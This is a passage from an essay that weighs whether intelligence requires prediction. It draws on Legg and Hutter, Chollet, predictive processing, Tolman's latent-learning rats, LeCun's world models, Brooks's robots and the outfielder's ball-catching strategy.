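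One of their examples distinguishes intelligence from success. A stranger points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note after each "yes" and keeping it after each "no". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will say "yes", but this time the stranger shoots anyone who does. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, because it was the best bet on the evidence. The formula captures this without referring to the player's internal workings, because it averages results over many environments, and the pattern continues in most of the simple ones.

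*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Leike and Hutter's result also means that the scores depend heavily on the choice of universal computer. The measure is therefore more useful for defining intelligence than for comparing the intelligence of two agents.

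François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raises a different objection, that high performance may only reflect knowledge that designers built in or an enormous amount of practice. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it had to generalise. Suppose two couriers start with the same knowledge and both learn to choose the best route 95% of the time, but one needs ten trips and the other needs a thousand. Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours that courier, who loses less reward while learning, but Chollet measures the speed of learning directly. Neither definition requires the courier to predict anything.

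### Intelligence as prediction

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good scientific definition should be close to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful and simple. Chen prefers prediction to the other five, which include reward maximisation and learning efficiency. Definitions based on goals don't explain how an agent reaches them. Prediction helps explain this, because an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions can compare them and choose. Many intelligence tests also involve prediction, since they ask people to continue a sequence of shapes or numbers, and it is fairly easy to check whether a person's or machine's prediction was right.

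Chen then raises several objections to this definition. If two people both expect rain and only one takes an umbrella, the definition counts them as equally intelligent because they predicted equally well. A student who realises they will be late for class has predicted well, but the prediction alone doesn't explain why they start to run. The definition would also count weather forecasting systems as intelligent and make creativity hard to explain.

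To solve these problems, Chen redefines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, and the other reserves olive presses and makes a fortune by renting them out. By Chen's definition, the second person is more intelligent because they benefit more from the same forecast.

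The new definition requires the benefit to come from the agent's predictions, so it includes the claim about mechanism. Chen supports this requirement by arguing that an agent without predictions would in effect act at random. The policy-gradient courier is a counterexample because it improves with practice without estimating anything.

Chen could answer that the courier makes what he calls reactive predictions, which rely on fast pattern recognition, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. But if every well-adapted response counts as a prediction, the definition covers the same agents as one based on performance, and the word "prediction" adds nothing. Chen also grants that someone who thinks of many possible actions can be highly intelligent even if their forecasts are inaccurate, which makes prediction one of several components of intelligence.

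### The predictive brain

Kenneth Craik proposed a mechanism of thought in which organisms try out actions in a mental model. In *On Intelligence* (2004), Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who turned to neuroscience, made prediction both the mechanism and the definition of intelligence. He argued that behaviour cannot be the criterion, because a person who lies still in the dark and thinks is intelligent. In his theory, the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and constantly predicts what the senses will report next. If someone moved the handle of your front door by a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, which suggests that your brain had predicted where it would be.

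The philosophers Jakob Hohwy, in *The Predictive Mind* (2013), and Andy Clark, in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), developed a related theory called predictive processing. It holds that higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels, and the lower levels send back only the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The higher levels then revise their predictions, making larger changes when the incoming signal is reliable.

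Chen's student, for example, expects a walk of 30 minutes but is only halfway after 20 minutes, which suggests a total of 40. If the old estimate and the new evidence are equally reliable, the revised estimate is 35 minutes. If the evidence is three times as reliable, the revised estimate is (30 + 3 × 40)/4 = 37.5 minutes. The student can also reduce the error by running, which is how active inference explains action.

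Hohwy and Clark draw different conclusions from this. Hohwy describes a brain shut inside the skull that has to infer what lies outside. Clark stresses that the brain predicts in order to act and can leave much of the work to the body and its surroundings, so he accepts a good deal of what critics of internal models say.

When an unexpected tone follows a series of identical ones, the brain produces a distinctive electrical response called the mismatch negativity. Supporters of prediction-centred accounts interpret it as a prediction-error signal. Part of the response may have a simpler cause, since neurons respond less and less to a repeated tone and a new tone activates neurons that haven't been responding repeatedly. Even conclusive evidence of this kind would show only that human brains predict, and other intelligent systems might not need to.

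### Learning a maze before there is food in it

The classic evidence that animals learn about their environment without a reward comes from a 1930 experiment by the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions, each with one correct turn and one dead end. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards.

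The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, and those that never did improved only slightly. The third group performed like the rats without food until day 11. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, its errors fell abruptly to about the level of the rats that had always found food. Tolman concluded that the third group had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

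A simple Q-learner would not improve so suddenly. Before day 11 all its values would be zero. The first meal would raise only the value of the last correct turn, the next day's run would raise the value of the turn before it, and the effect would take 14 daily runs to reach the first junction. An agent that had learned the transition function could work out the whole route after one meal.

However, the rats need not have had a full model. A successor representation would also have let them revise their value estimates as soon as one place acquired a reward. The rats that never found food also improved slightly, and they may have disliked dead ends or found being taken out of the maze rewarding. The experiment therefore shows learning before any food, but not necessarily before any reward. It is still strong evidence against the view that animals learn only by strengthening responses that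 lead to reward.

### LeCun's case for world models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that machines should learn as animals do, largely by observing. In a 2022 paper he proposed an agent with a world model that predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module that scores those results, and an actor that searches for the actions with the lowest cost. The world model predicts an abstract description of the next situation instead of every pixel, because much of the detail in a scene is unpredictable and irrelevant.

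LeCun left Meta in 2025 to build such systems at a new company, AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Paris in July that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on. But this comparison counts bytes, and what we see changes little from one moment to the next, so the difference in useful information may be much smaller.

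LeCun's opponents also train their systems by prediction, so this dispute is about what to predict. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes LeCun's view that a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". It also quotes Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, as saying that world models learn the statistical structure of space and time. A program that only continues videos could meet Li's description but not LeCun's.

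LeCun's argument is mainly about the most practical route to general intelligence. It is plausible as a claim about efficiency for robots, since text contains little about how a cup feels in the hand. It doesn't show that a text predictor has no world model, and the Qwen Team's results count against that stronger claim.

### Robots, governors and direct perception

The best-known attack on internal models came from robotics. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks described robots he had built in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors, and higher layers could override lower ones, but no part of the robot kept a map or a plan. Herbert, a robot from the same laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm started reaching when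 its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers.

Brooks argued that perception and movement took far longer to evolve than abstract reasoning, so they are probably the hard part of intelligence, and engineers should begin with them. He rejected both the need for a central model and the plan to build one first.

Wilson and Golonka (2013) describe an even simpler case in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*. Small robots had a single rule, to turn away from any obstacle they detected, but the experimenters had switched off their front sensors. A robot therefore pushed any block directly ahead of it until it turned to avoid something else and left the block behind. Several robots together gathered scattered blocks into heaps. They appeared to be tidying up, although nothing in their programs referred to heaps.

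In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that thinking might work like James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve a little, and when it slows down they drop and open it. The governor does this without measuring the speed, comparing it with a target or calculating a correction, as another engineer's design might. Van Gelder argued that arm angle and engine speed influence each other continuously, and that describing this relationship in terms of representations works badly.

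Critics answer that the angle of the arms does carry information about speed, and that the valve uses it. Like a simple cruise control, the governor also leaves an error in speed. Under a heavier load, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed because the arms must hang lower to keep the valve further open. Francis and Wonham's principle implies that removing this error requires a component that models the load. Watt's governor therefore shows that approximate control can do without a model, which is a weaker conclusion than van Gelder wanted.

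The psychologist James Gibson held that the light reaching a moving animal already contains the information the animal needs to act, so its brain doesn't have to reconstruct the scene or infer what is there. Suppose the image of an approaching ball is 2 degrees wide and growing by 1 degree per second. At constant speed, the ball will arrive in 2/1 = 2 seconds, whatever its size or distance. An animal that responds to this ratio can prepare for the ball's arrival without simulating it.

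### Catching a ball without knowing where it will land

A baseball outfielder seems to need a prediction, because the ball will come down somewhere else several seconds later. Seville Chapman, a physicist, showed in 1968 that fielders could manage without one. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, so that

tan α = height of the ball / horizontal distance to the ball

Suppose the ball leaves the bat with a horizontal speed of 20 metres per second and an upward speed of 20, and ignore air resistance. With gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared, its height after t seconds is 5t(4 − t), and it lands after 4 seconds, 80 metres away. Three fielders who stand still would see tan α change as follows:

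| Time | Ball lands at the fielder | Ball lands 10 m in front | Ball lands 10 m behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2 s | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 s | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Tan α rises at a constant rate when the fielder is in the right place, more and more slowly when the fielder is too far back, and faster and faster when the fielder is too far forward. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* describes the same three cases using the acceleration of the ball's image on an imaginary screen, which is zero, negative or positive respectively. The fielder only needs to run forwards when the image slows down and backwards when it speeds up, a strategy called optical acceleration cancellation.

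The algebra shows why it works. If the fielder runs so that tan α = ct for some constant c, the horizontal distance to the ball must be

5t(4 − t)/(ct) = (5/c)(4 − t)

This shrinks to zero at exactly 4 seconds, whatever c is. The fielder who starts 10 metres too far back sees tan α begin to rise at 20/90, or 0.222, per second. To keep it rising at that rate, the fielder must run forwards at a steady 2.5 metres per second, which covers the 10 metres just as the ball arrives. The fielder does this without calculating where or when the ball will land. The fielder's speed still contains information about the landing point, because an observer who knew the flight time could work out the landing point from it.

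### Do people catch balls this way?

Fielders chasing an ordinary fly ball run in much the same way whether they predict the landing point or cancel acceleration, so ordinary catches can't show which method they use. Brown University (2010) describes an experiment by Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren that could tell the two methods apart. Twelve college baseball and softball players wore headsets and ran after virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. The players' movements matched the cancellation method, and Warren concluded that they didn't need to compute a landing point. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite research in which fielders kept cancelling acceleration even for high pop-ups, whose paths are far from parabolic.

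Wilson and Golonka add that a fielder who knew the landing point should run straight to it, but real fielders usually follow a curve. Cancellation also lets fielders correct their mistakes, because a fielder who is off course still sees the ball speed up or slow down.

More recent work supports prediction. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, made virtual gravity 10% weaker than normal, normal, or 10% stronger. Their participants ran towards balls launched from 40 metres away that came down 3 metres from where they stood. The researchers compared cancellation with a model that keeps updating a prediction of where and when the ball will land. At launch it estimates the flight time as

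T = 2sγ′/(gθ)

where s is the ball's true diameter, θ its apparent size, γ′ the rate at which it climbs in the field of view, and g gravity. Someone who assumes normal gravity when it is 10% stronger will overestimate the flight time by 10%, and will run differently as a result.

The participants' paths changed with gravity as the predictive model implied. The best fit gave normal gravity a weight of about 19% and the simulated gravity 81%, so people seem to have adjusted most of the way to what they saw. The cancellation model could not reproduce the pattern, even with extra adjustable parameters. The predictive model also produces curved paths, because it controls sideways and forward movement separately, so Wilson and Golonka's argument from curved paths fails. Aguado and López-Moliner reconcile their results with Fink's by noting that the two models are almost indistinguishable when gravity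 doesn't change. But their participants ran only a few metres and never learned whether they had reached the right place, so the result may not carry over to an outfielder's long run.

Some catches are hard to explain by cancellation alone. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on the ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) simulated a catcher that plans with a model of the ball's flight and accounts for its own uncertainty. If the catcher had time to watch the ball throughout, its movements followed the known catching rules, including cancellation, although nobody had programmed them in. If the ball was too fast to reach while running sideways or backwards, the catcher turned away and ran, as Mays did. Reaction time and noise determined whether it behaved reactively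 or predictively.

A planner with poor forecasts may look reactive, so movements that fit a simple rule are weak evidence that the rule produces them. The mathematics still shows that a fielder can catch a ball without predicting where it will land, even if people often do predict it. This refutes the claim that every skilled response to a future event needs an internal forecast.

### Can a collection of such tricks be general?

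Defenders of world models reply that these methods work only for narrow tasks. Wilson and Golonka agree that cancellation is not a general solution to interception, and say that embodied solutions always solve specific tasks. Mastering cancellation does not teach a fielder where to stand before the batter swings. Even deciding whether a ball is worth chasing may require more than cancellation. Wilson and Golonka think fielders can see directly that a ball is out of reach, because it still seems to accelerate when they are running flat out. But Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people do not use cancellation to judge whether they can catch a ball.

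Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that the hard cases for Brooks and Gibson involve things that are absent, such as a distant town or an event that never happened. The courier, for instance, can't perceive tomorrow's weather today. The theorems on many-goal agents are related, since they apply to agents that can pursue long sequences of goals.

One counter-reply is that behaviour that seems to need a model has often turned out not to need one. Babies between about 7 and 12 months who have repeatedly found a toy at place A will reach for A again after watching someone hide it at place B. Psychologists used to explain this by saying that the babies did not fully understand that objects continue to exist when hidden. Esther Thelen and colleagues instead modelled the reach itself, as a competition between a memory of earlier reaches and what the baby now sees. Later experiments produced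 the same error with no hidden toy, and in two-year-olds when the reaching task was harder. But Thelen's model explains a mistake, and it is not purely reactive because it contains a memory.

Wilson and Golonka also describe *Portia*, a jumping spider that takes long detours to reach its prey and loses sight of it on the way. They attribute the detours to the way the spider scans the scene beforehand, and conclude that it perceives a route rather than planning one. But the spider must still retain something from the scan to guide it once the prey is out of sight.

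Nerve signals take time to travel, so many researchers think the brain needs an internal model to predict where the hand is during fast movements. *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* (Bingham, 2021) describes controllers that use information about time to contact instead of distance, and shows that they remain stable despite these delays. If Bingham is right, even rapid reaching doesn't require an internal model.

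None of this explains how an agent with many special methods chooses among them, a question that *Computational elements of natural vision* raises about catching. Belousov and colleagues' catcher never has to choose a rule, because one planner produces whichever behaviour suits the circumstances. A reactive agent would need further rules for switching between rules, which its designer or evolution would have to supply for every new kind of situation. This suggests that a model becomes more economical as the range of tasks grows, which supports prediction as the practical route, though it doesn't prove that a general reactive agent is impossible.

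### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block challenged behavioural definitions of intelligence by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table. It would perform as well as a person, but few people would call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this objection applies to any test that considers only external behaviour.

It applies to their own measure too. A finite set of environments carries nearly all the weight in the sum, and AIXI collects almost all the reward it can expect in them within a finite number of steps. A finite table could list AIXI's action for every history up to that length, and it would score almost as highly as AIXI without predicting anything. With ten possible percepts at each step and a hundred steps, the table would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a definition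 has to cover imaginary cases as well as practical ones.

One response is to accept that the table is intelligent, however strange that seems. The computer scientist David Dowe proposed another, which is to also require that a machine have a compressed representation of its subject. This would bring prediction into the definition, because compressing data well is mathematically equivalent to predicting it well. But an agent can also compress its policy. The fielder's rule is a very short description of how to handle any ordinary fly ball, and it contains no forecast of where the ball will go.

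Chollet's definition excludes the lookup table for a different reason, which is that it acquires no skill. Everything it can do was in it from the beginning, and any intelligence it displays belongs to the process that filled it in. On this view, the table lacks intelligence because it doesn't learn, and an agent can learn without predicting.

The four definitions therefore classify the difficult cases differently:

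| System | Performance in many environments | Efficiency of learning | Prediction alone | Prediction plus benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting program | Very low | Low | High within its field | None |
| Vast lookup table | Very high | None | None | None |
| Simplest policy-gradient learner | Low | Low | None | None |

The policy-gradient learner is the most informative case because it is a real system. It starts untrained, improves with practice and predicts nothing. If it counts as even slightly intelligent, prediction is not part of the definition of intelligence. It scores low in the first two columns because it learns about an action only by taking it and has to start again when the reward changes, whereas Tolman and Honzik's rats needed only one meal to adjust.
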